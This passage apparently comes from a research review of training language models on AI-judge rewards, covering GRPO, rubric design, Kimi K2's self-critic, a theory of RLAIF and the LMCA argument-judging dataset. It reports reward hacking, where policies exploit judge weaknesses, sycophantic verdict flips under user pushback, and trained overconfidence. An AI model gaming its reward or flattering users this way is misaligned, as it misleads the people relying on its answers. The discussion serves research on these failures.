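where "clip" replaces any value outside the stated range with the nearest end of it. Liu and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.3 when they trained their judges. For an answer with a positive advantage, the update gains nothing by making a token more than 1.3 times as likely as before.

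A single false positive does limited damage, and random errors tend to cancel out over many batches. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the effect compounds. If a word has a 1% chance of appearing, ten updates in a row that each raise that chance by the full 30% bring it to about 14%.

The usual version gives one reward for the whole answer, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If objection D contains one irrelevant sentence, the update reinforces that sentence along with the rest.

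Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when all the scores are close, which matters especially with AI judges. If four nearly identical answers have expected scores of 6.0, 6.1, 6.1 and 6.2, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the gap between the best and worst counts for as much as the gap between 3 and 8 did above. A difference of 0.2 may be only noise in the judge's probabilities.

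*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that this division biases training on verifiable tasks by giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. It also found a bias in how the original algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer. Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer gets a fifth of the penalty that each token in a bad 200-token answer gets, so training does less to discourage long bad answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", that drops the division by the standard deviation and corrects the averaging.

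### Designing the judge

The judge in the worked example scored each answer separately, which researchers call pointwise scoring. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two answers, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. The judge only has to choose the better answer, so it doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent across thousands of questions. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight answers need eight pointwise scores but form 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

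Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this especially in small models. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of comparisons. Neither pairwise comparison nor averaging protects against an answer that fools the judge. If objection A fooled the judge in every comparison with the other three, it would have a win rate of 1 and again get the highest advantage.

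Rubrics raise a similar trade-off between generality and detail. The 16 principles of Constitutional AI applied to every prompt, like a fixed rubric. Many newer systems write a separate rubric for each question. *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, has a language model write three to five criteria based on a query and four existing answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that criteria draw on expert knowledge, give factual correctness more weight than style, and be clear enough for a judge to apply without outside knowledge.

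That last requirement makes judging easier but makes the rubric harder to write. A useful rubric for the Aunt Dahlia task would have to state that a report of someone's belief is not a moral claim, and that the objection should target the premise that all her beliefs are true. A fairly weak judge could apply those criteria, but whoever writes them must first answer the question. A model that misunderstands the argument will write a rubric that rewards the misunderstanding.

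*QUBRIC* (2026) illustrates the risk. Its rubric-writing model compares an answer from a stronger model with one from the policy. Its instructions are to turn the better answer's strengths into critical criteria and to treat whatever the two answers share as probably essential. If both answers made the mistake of objecting that the belief premise contains an "ought", the rubric could require that objection. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead has a model research the question before writing criteria, and the model in training can do this itself. Research helps when the missing piece is a fact or a published reply, but it helps less when sources disagree about how much an intuition should count.

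Developers must also decide whether the judge should change during training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the judge in its main experiments and trains only the policy. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training, which makes progress easier to interpret, but any weakness in the judge stays there for the policy to exploit. *Reward Engine* (2026) tries to find such weaknesses beforehand by testing the reward on counterexamples. It repairs the failures, checks that each repaired version still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the result.

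The alternative is to keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers. *DeepSeekMath* did this with its reward model, mixing in 10% of older data, presumably to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Its labels came from checking mathematical answers, so each round added new information about correctness. For conceptual questions, the new labels must come from a person or another model.

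*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge before training the policy. Several frontier models apply a rubric to the same answer, and for criteria that need judgment, the judge earns reward by matching their median score. The median gives the judge a checkable target and reduces the effect of a single outlying score, but it can't correct an error that most of the frontier models make.

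The judge may be the same model as the policy. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a single saved version of a model as both the judge and the starting policy. A stronger judge is usually safer. When Lee and colleagues tested judges on summaries, the largest agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. *MatrixReward* trains an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 35-billion-parameter judge from the same Qwen family. It then uses the same judge to score the finished policy on its benchmarks, so those scores aren't an independent check.

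A separate judge also requires a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy, because the judges had to reason about every answer the policy produced.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often in little detail. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the more informative. K2 is no longer a leading model, but the report shows how one developer combined these choices in a trillion-parameter model.

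K2 acts as both policy and judge. It writes several answers to a prompt and then, as the critic, ranks them through pairwise comparisons. Moonshot first trained it to judge by fine-tuning it on preference data. The critic applies three kinds of criteria. The general ones cover clarity, natural conversation and a grounded tone. Human staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The third kind is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the report lists two such rules. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The critic may weigh the criteria against its own assessment of quality, except for any rules that Moonshot marks as mandatory.

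If K2 judged only its own essays, its standards could drift as its writing changed. Moonshot therefore keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the policy writes solutions to a maths problem, and the answer key shows which are correct. The report doesn't give the exact method, but the obvious one is to train the critic to prefer the correct solutions. Because these solutions come from the current policy, the critic keeps up with the kinds of error the policy makes.

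Moonshot says this grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data. Some of the benefit probably carries over to open questions. A critic trained on many fluent but wrong solutions may learn to give fluency less weight when it judges an essay too. But an answer key for maths contains no information about whether make-believe is a game, and the report doesn't separately test how much the critic improved at judging open questions.

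The learning rule resembles GRPO without being quite the same. For each answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, training minimises

$$\left(r_i - \bar{r} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being updated, and $\tau$ controls how cautious the update is. The expression is zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r_i-\bar{r})/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, an answer 0.5 above average would become about 1.65 times as likely, and one 0.01 above average would hardly change. Since the rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it avoids inflating tiny differences.

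In the report's appendix, Moonshot warns that the scoring may favour responses that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective topics. It gives two reasons. The rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", which Moonshot regards as often uninformative. The criteria also reward a single, definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

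That tradeoff may be acceptable for a question about which restaurant to book, but for a conceptual question, the hedge may be the most accurate part of the answer. Experts disagreed widely about the objection involving the person born without legs, and a good answer would explain that the objection's strength depends on a disputed comparison. Under these criteria, such an answer could lose to one that declares the objection decisive, even if the critic applies the rules as written.

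### Why might a model learn from its own verdicts?

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) argues that training a model on its own judgments can improve it, even though this seems to add no information, because the model doesn't use everything it represents internally when it writes. Internet text contains many discussions of which behaviour is harmful, so a model trained on it learns to distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless. But the model was trained to predict text of every kind, most of which has nothing to do with harm, so by default the distinction has little influence on what it writes. Prompting the model to choose the less harmful of two answers makes it use the distinction, and training on those choices increases the distinction's influence on its writing.

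The wifi example fits this account well because the model recommended the app but could identify what was wrong with the recommendation as soon as it was prompted to.

Young turns the idea into a mathematical model. The internal state of the language model when it processes an answer is a list of numbers, $h$. Young then makes three assumptions, each of which says that something depends on $h$ in a linear way:

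$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true quality} &= h \cdot v^* + \text{noise}\\
\log P(\text{writing the answer}) &= h \cdot w + \text{constant}\\
P(\text{preferring answer 1 to 2}) &= \sigma\big((h_1 - h_2)\cdot v_c\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the preference model. The direction $v^*$ points towards better answers, $w$ towards answers the model tends to write, and $v_c$ towards answers it prefers when judging by a given constitution. In Young's paper, "quality" means safety.

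Under these assumptions, training on the model's verdicts changes its writing direction from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$, where $\lambda$ is larger when training lets the policy move further from its starting point. For small $\lambda$, average quality rises if and only if

$$(\Sigma_w v_c)\cdot v^* > 0,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes how $h$ varies across the answers that the model writes. If it varies equally in all directions, the condition is just that $v_c$ points at least slightly towards $v^*$.

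In Young's two-dimensional example, true safety lies along $(1, 0)$. The model writes along $(0.1, 0.995)$, so safety barely affects its answers, but it judges along $(0.95, 0.31)$. With $\lambda = 1$, training changes the writing direction to $(1.05, 1.305)$. After scaling to length 1, the safety component is 0.63, up from 0.1. If a bad constitution made the model judge along $(-0.8, 0.6)$ instead, the safety component would be about −0.40, and training would push the model toward unsafe answers.

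For the writer to improve, the judge doesn't need to be accurate, or even better than the writer, as long as its preferences are positively related to quality. But this result holds only for small changes to the policy. It could explain why accuracy rose at first in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, but it doesn't cover the later fall. Young acknowledges that the analysis leaves out reward hacking.

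The theory also implies a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true quality and the best estimate of it that the model's internal state allows. When choosing between two answers, even the best constitution falls short of a perfect judge by an average of

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. With $\rho = 0.8$, the model misses a fifth of what a perfect judge would gain by always picking the better answer. More verdicts from the same model can't close this gap, because the missing information isn't there to extract. Young proves the result for a choice between two answers and says that standard arguments extend it to trained policies.

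Larger models presumably have a higher $\rho$, and Young cites Lee and colleagues' finding that larger judges are better, as measured by how often they agreed with people. The judge's size had a much smaller effect on the trained policy. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time when the largest judge was used in training and 68% when the smallest was used, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the claim that a mediocre judge can still help, but it is weak evidence that the judge's quality limited the result.

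Young predicts that training will do harm when the constitution draws out a preference that conflicts with true quality. For example, a developer might tell a judge to favour answers that are authentic and not preachy, and accidentally make it favour unsafe ones. The method should also fail for values that were rare or absent in the training text, such as those raised by new ethical dilemmas. Repeated rounds are risky because the same constitution may draw out a different preference once training has changed the model.

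Another failure occurs with qualities that are best in moderation, such as assertiveness and level of detail, two of Young's examples. Pushing a model that is too timid towards assertiveness helps until it reaches the right level, after which the same push does harm. Kimi K2's preference for confident answers looks like a case of this, since more confidence isn't always better.

The paper contains no new experiments, and its explanation of the gap between writing and judging assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Young shows that the gap is large if the constitution points almost exactly towards true quality, but doesn't show that real constitutions do. The evidence Young cites is mainly about harm and refusal, where other researchers had found a single internal direction that controls whether chat models refuse requests and is present even before safety training.

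It is unclear whether models represent the strength of philosophical arguments in a similar way. Training text contains many assessments of well-known objections, so a model may know more about trolley cases than its first draft shows. It has less to draw on when an argument is unfamiliar. When Claude Opus 4 overrated the failed Aunt Dahlia objection, it may have learned the relevant distinction but not applied it, in which case a better rubric could help. If it had never learned the distinction, rewording the rubric would not make its verdicts on that argument worth training on.

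## How well can AI judges tell good arguments from bad ones?

One way to test AI judges is to have experts rate a large set of arguments and check how closely a model's ratings match theirs. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument, for this purpose. Models have become much better at matching the expert ratings since late 2024, but as of August 2026, the experts still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them.

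### The LMCA dataset

Each item in LMCA pairs a text arguing for some claim, called a position, with a critique that objects to it. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Cooper and colleagues took many of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and students' philosophy coursework, and wrote some themselves. The version in their 2025 paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote about half of the critiques. By August 2026, they had expanded the dataset to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings.

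Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. One scale, centrality, measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false. Another, strength, measures how fully the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two scores gives the fraction by which the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position.

For example, a position might be that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, which makes Z 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be only 50% likely, which is a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique's strength is 0.6, centrality times strength is 0.2, and a reader should lower the probability of Z by a fifth, from 75% to 60%.

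Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. A critique can be entirely correct and still worthless if it only attacks a minor detail. The other scales cover clarity, "dead weight" (text that contributes nothing to the argument) and whether the critique addresses a single issue. For the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity and mistakes. A complete refutation in muddled, error-filled prose might get 0.5.

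Under the rubric, appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength, so a critique that only says most philosophers reject dualism scores 0 for strength. If a position is ambiguous, the rater gives extra weight to the plausible reading against which the critique does worst.

When two experts' ratings of a critique differ widely, they discuss it, and either may add a revised rating while the original stays on record. To test how well this works, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less.

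In three cases, the raters' scores stayed far apart. One was the dispute about the person born without legs. Another concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about how far anyone making such a proposal would already have taken the loss of that right into account. In the third case, the raters interpreted a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. Across the dataset, differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences in philosophical outlook.

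### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge can differ from the experts just by being more generous. To set this aside, one of Cooper and colleagues' two measures looks only at how the judge ranks critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert gives critiques $i$ and $j$ overall scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, with $r_i > r_j$. The judge's loss on this pair is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge also prefers } i,\\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if the judge scores them equally},\\ r_i - r_j & \text{if the judge prefers } j. \end{cases}$$

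If the expert's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, ranking the two in the wrong order gives a loss of only 0.02. A small loss is sensible here because a difference that small may be noise. The ranking error is the loss averaged over all pairs for a position, and then over positions.

In the 2025 paper, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, and Claude Opus 4 had 0.099. Random ratings get half the pairs wrong, so GPT-5 got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighting each by the gap between the expert's scores. Several small models did no better than chance.

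Longer reasoning made little difference. All the judges wrote out some reasoning before giving a score, but switching on an extended "thinking" mode lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error only from 0.090 to 0.086, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of thinking mainly on maths and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. The judges' short prompt also left out most of the rubric, so some of their errors may come from missing instructions, such as the raters' convention for ambiguous positions.

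### How Claude Opus 4 went wrong

Opus 4's written reasoning shows where it went wrong on the failed objection that the Aunt Dahlia argument's premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Opus first summarised the argument correctly, noting that this premise "describes what someone believes". It then gave the objection 1.0 for centrality, as all three experts did. If the premise did contain an "ought", the argument would fail.

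In the next step, Opus mistakenly concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" because the content of the belief is a moral claim. It called this supposed trick a well-known fallacy and therefore gave the objection a high score for strength. It also gave the objection 1.0 for correctness, where the experts gave 0.2, 0 and 0, and praised it as focused and devastating.

Opus wrote that the premise describes a belief, which was the fact it needed, but failed to use this a few lines later. That suggests it had learned the relevant distinction but didn't apply it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. When they added worked examples to the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some but not all of these mistakes.

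The ranking error might not reflect this mistake. Cooper gave the failed objection an overall score of 0 and the successful one a 1. A judge that gave them 0.9 and 0.95 would rank them correctly and have a loss of zero, while a judge that gave them 0.9 and 0.85 would have a loss of 1, the largest possible. A judge can therefore have a low ranking error and still give bad arguments high scores, as long as it scores good arguments higher. If a policy never wrote the successful objection during training, the failed one would rank at the top of its batch.

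### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Two other tests contribute 20% each.

The first, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, if one instance of a model estimates the probability of claim A and another estimates the probability that A and B are both true, the second estimate should not be higher. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a topic. Passing the test is weaker evidence in its favour, since a model that gave both claims a probability of zero would pass however likely they were.

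The second, DTBench, covers decision theory, especially situations where an agent faces a copy of itself or an accurate prediction of its own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. Philosophers disagree about whether you should take both, but it is usually clear what a given theory recommends, so questions about decision theory can have right answers. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%. Another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, don't count towards the score. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first group right, which leaves little room for this part of the index to measure further improvement.

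According to Epoch AI, the index scores a model on LMCA by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. This measure differs from the ranking error, but uniform leniency affects neither. Leniency towards particular kinds of bad argument does lower the correlation.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. Zero corresponds to guessing. A perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the expert ratings are themselves noisy, so the realistic maximum for the whole index is

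$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91.$$

Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would need at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6 overall. Its ratings therefore correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or higher, against an estimated ceiling of 0.85.

Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. If the trend has held, models released since August 2026 score higher than Opus 5. General ability only roughly predicts the ranking, though. Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many outside benchmarks but scored lower on this one, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused.

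### Training a judge on expert ratings

Also in August 2026, the LMCA team reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* that a small amount of expert data can make a mid-sized model a much better judge. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

Judges usually reason in writing before they give a score, which makes them hard to train on LMCA. The experts recorded scores but seldom their reasoning, and writing example reasoning for hundreds of critiques would take far more work than rating them. The team therefore had Qwen answer immediately with a single digit from 0 to 9. They used the expected score as the rating, as Liu and colleagues did with their judges. The expected score is the same every time, whereas written reasoning varies between runs.

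In a preliminary check, reasoning lowered Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, from 0.065 to 0.050.

Training on the expected score alone would have a flaw. If the expert's rating is 0.5, the model could match it by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which amounts to saying that the critique is either worthless or perfect. The team instead gave the model a whole distribution to match, a bell curve (Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating:

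$$q_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k.$$

Here $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the digit scale, $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to digit $k$. With a rating of 4.5 and a width of 1, the target puts about 35% on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and very little on the rest. The loss therefore grows as the model's prediction gets further from the expert's rating, which suits uncertain ratings.

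The team froze Qwen's original weights and trained a small set of added ones. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and went through each training set three times. The trained model beat the untrained one on all five test sets. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote out its reasoning, and its score was averaged over three attempts.

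Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the team trained another copy for twelve epochs, and the ranking error fell by about half compared with the untrained model:

| Judge | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer-trained model was trained on 262 critiques, compared with 343 for the three-epoch version, because the team set some aside to monitor its progress. By the end it reproduced the training ratings almost exactly, but it had also improved on critiques outside its training set. That improvement is striking for so little data, though it comes from a single split of the data.

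The team concludes that models can already judge conceptual arguments better than they do with ordinary prompting. That is plausible, since 262 examples are unlikely to teach a model much philosophy. But part of the gain may come from learning the raters' conventions, such as the rule that a critique should answer the least favourable plausible reading of a position. Training used the short prompt, so the model could learn these conventions only from the ratings. A judge that learns them will agree with the experts more often without understanding arguments any better. Giving the untrained model the full rubric would help separate the two explanations.

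### Has the judge learned to recognise style?

Most of the improvement was in scoring low-quality critiques. One test split had 100 critiques with expert ratings of 0.1 or less, 58 written by models and 42 by people. Before training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 a score that high.

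The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. If so, the training might have taught it only to distrust text that sounds like a model wrote it, which would work well on this dataset. Cooper and colleagues warned that LMCA's model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They suspected a judge could do well by picking up on such differences. The raters could often tell who had written a critique, even though they weren't shown this information.

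How the critiques were selected offers another explanation. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and had their best AI judges score them. They then selected critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Weak critiques that appeal to AI judges are therefore overrepresented, so the 29% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary bad argument would fool a judge. The team replies in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* that this selection was fairly weak and that nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

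To test the style explanation, the team reworded the critiques and had the trained and untrained judges rate them again. The trained judge kept its advantage and its individual ratings hardly changed, which rules out that it had merely memorised phrases from the training set. The untrained judge's ratings hardly changed either. If its high scores for bad critiques came from their exact wording, those scores should have changed more.

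The Mandarin results are less clear. Translation removes English phrasing altogether, and on two of the five splits the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The team suspects it stopped training too early, because the model trained for twelve epochs was almost as accurate in Mandarin as in English. However, the team reports longer training for only one split.

Neither test removes every shortcut. Rewording or translating a long critique usually leaves it long, and Cooper and colleagues had noted that their own long critiques were nearly always strong. Rewording and translation also preserve the number of points, the presence of a worked example and a habit of raising generic worries. The team acknowledges that superficial cues could remain. A more demanding test would compare only critiques of similar length from the same source, so that a judge could not use length or authorship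 to tell which was better.

### Whose judgment does the judge learn?

Another worry is that LMCA mostly records one person's judgment. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the newer version. A model that matches these ratings may have learned what Cooper finds convincing.

The paper's main reply is that Cooper's colleagues, rating independently, came closer to her scores than any model did. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques. His ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208, on a measure that averages the differences across the scales and gives the overall score half the weight. Two other raters had similar results. Cooper also checked her largest disagreements with the best AI judges, in case their ratings reflected something she had missed. On the 52-critique test set, she found that rereading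 her own ratings helped much more than seeing the models' verdicts.

This shows that the ratings follow a standard that several people can apply, though philosophers outside the project might apply a different one.

A study of legal arguments found far less agreement. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and choose which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, barely above chance.

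Several differences could explain why the LMCA raters did so much better than the law graduates. The LMCA raters had a rubric and discussed their disagreements. LMCA also contains many plainly bad critiques, which are easy to agree on, whereas the legal arguments all came from capable models trying to win. And the law graduates were predicting what would persuade somebody else, not judging whether an argument was good. Still, the result is a reason to check that experts agree before training a judge on their comparisons.

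### AI judges and split court decisions

Suttle and Lillis mainly studied how much an AI judge's verdict depends on the quality of the advocate. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed with one another, so the cases, like conceptual questions, had no uncontroversial right answer. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote short arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges (some were the same model with different reasoning settings) then read the facts and one argument from each side, and picked a winner.

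The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pairs, the figure ranged from 63% to just over 90%. Some advantage is desirable because better arguments should win more often, but it also means the winning side can depend heavily on which model argued for it.

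The order of the arguments affected the judges' verdicts, although it should not have. When Suttle and Lillis reran cases with the order of the two sides reversed, the large commercial models changed their verdict in 11% to 18% of trials. Smaller models were less stable, and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict 58% of the time. Most judges were much more consistent when they decided repeatedly on the facts alone, so randomness explains only part of these changes.

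GPT-5-nano also shows that a judge can look independent because it can't follow the arguments. In the main experiment, its verdicts depended on the advocate less than any other judge's did. But when it read only an argument against its earlier verdict, it reversed itself 82% of the time. Almost any argument apparently swayed it, so two opposing arguments cancelled out. Large models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom switched in either setting, which suggests that their verdicts came from their own assessment of the case.

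With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases after reading an opposing argument presented on its own. When the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict, it changed its verdict in 55% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, which models pick up when developers train them to be helpful. A judge that sees each answer afresh would avoid this problem, but a model that defends its own draft against a critic might not.

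The evidence is less clear on whether the judges responded to legal substance or to rhetoric. Suttle and Lillis had two copies of an advocate argue against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, so substance played some part, but the effect was usually small. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest figure was statistically significant on its own.

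The AI judges also had different preferences. Several Qwen models favoured the advocate that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer. Both law graduates agreed with the AI judges that GPT-5.1 was the best advocate. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges seem to have penalised something in GPT-4o's arguments that neither graduate considered a serious weakness.

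### Logic and rhetoric

If AI judges were good at assessing rhetoric but poor at assessing logic, their overall scores would be dangerous to use as a training reward. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics for logic (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetoric (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectic (whether it would help to resolve the disagreement). Twelve open-weight models made the same 13,952 comparisons, answering "A", "B" or "tie".

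The best of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the crowdworkers 53.0% of the time on logic, 52.8% on rhetoric and 53.0% on the dialectical question. It was no worse on logic than on the other two, but it wasn't very accurate on any of them. Always answering "A" would have matched the crowdworkers between 46% and 48% of the time.

Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement between the model and the crowdworkers as moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. That figure looks too high, because the same calculation gives 0.29 for random guessing and more than 0.41 for always answering "A", while an ordinary kappa would be about zero for both. If the model used the three answers about as often as the crowdworkers did, 53% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2. The researchers also used these comparisons to rank the arguments, and those rankings are somewhat informative,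 since the model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the crowdworkers'.

The nearly identical results for logic and rhetoric could mean that the model assessed each quality separately and equally well, or that one general impression determined all three of its answers. The crowdworkers may also have answered from a general impression. Only one person judged each pair, so there is no way to check how reliable their answers were. The models are also well behind current ones. Pairs in which one argument has better logic and the other has better rhetoric would give a clearer answer. The two Aunt Dahlia objections are close to such a pair, since the failed one is shorter and sounds right at first, while the successful one is more laborious to read.

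### From rating texts to supplying a reward

In all of these studies, the judge rates a fixed set of texts. When a judge's scores serve as the reward, training pushes the model toward arguments that the judge scores highly, and these may no longer resemble the texts on which researchers measured the judge's accuracy.

Rare mistakes also matter more in training than in a test. The fine-tuned Qwen judge gave none of 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose it is 1% and the policy writes eight worthless objections to an argument. The chance that at least one gets such a score is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. If one does, the update would reinforce it, whereas on a test set the same mistake would barely change the judge's average.

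Cooper and colleagues have also used a model to rate new critiques, as they describe in the introduction to the Conceptual Reasoning Index. One model writes a critique of an LMCA position, and another rates it after reading the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate. This is closer to using a model's ratings as a reward, because the critique is new. But the judge has expert ratings of other critiques of the same position, which it would lack on a new question, and the model that writes the critique hasn't been trained on the judge's scores.

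The LMCA team says the natural next step is to train a policy against its fine-tuned judge. It expects reward hacking to be a major challenge, because a policy could probably exploit the judge's weaknesses in many ways without reasoning any better.

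## What quality gains have been reported after training?

Researchers have used AI feedback to train policies on stories, essays, research reports, chat and moral verdicts, and most report gains. AI judges measured most of these gains. Human comparisons of the finished texts were small, with at most 50 prompts. None of the experiments measured whether training made a policy better at arguing about conceptual questions.

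### Critiques that the policy can use

A sound critique can still be of little use to the model that has to act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a martial-arts story by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A critic of the same size suggested local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and Qwen3-8B made most of them. A critic with 32 billion parameters suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue. Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and left most of the rest undone. An AI judge that saw the instruction, the draft and the critique, but not the revision, gave the larger critic's feedback 9.00 out of 10 and the smaller critic's 8.33. But the revision based on the larger critic's feedback scored 3.50 for how well it followed that feedback,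 against 8.75 for the revision based on the smaller critic's.

The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and the average effect is milder. Across 1,000 writing prompts, replacing a critic with one four to nine times its size made the critiques look slightly better but improved the revisions by no more than 0.15 points out of 10. Giving the same critique to a larger writer improved the revisions by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

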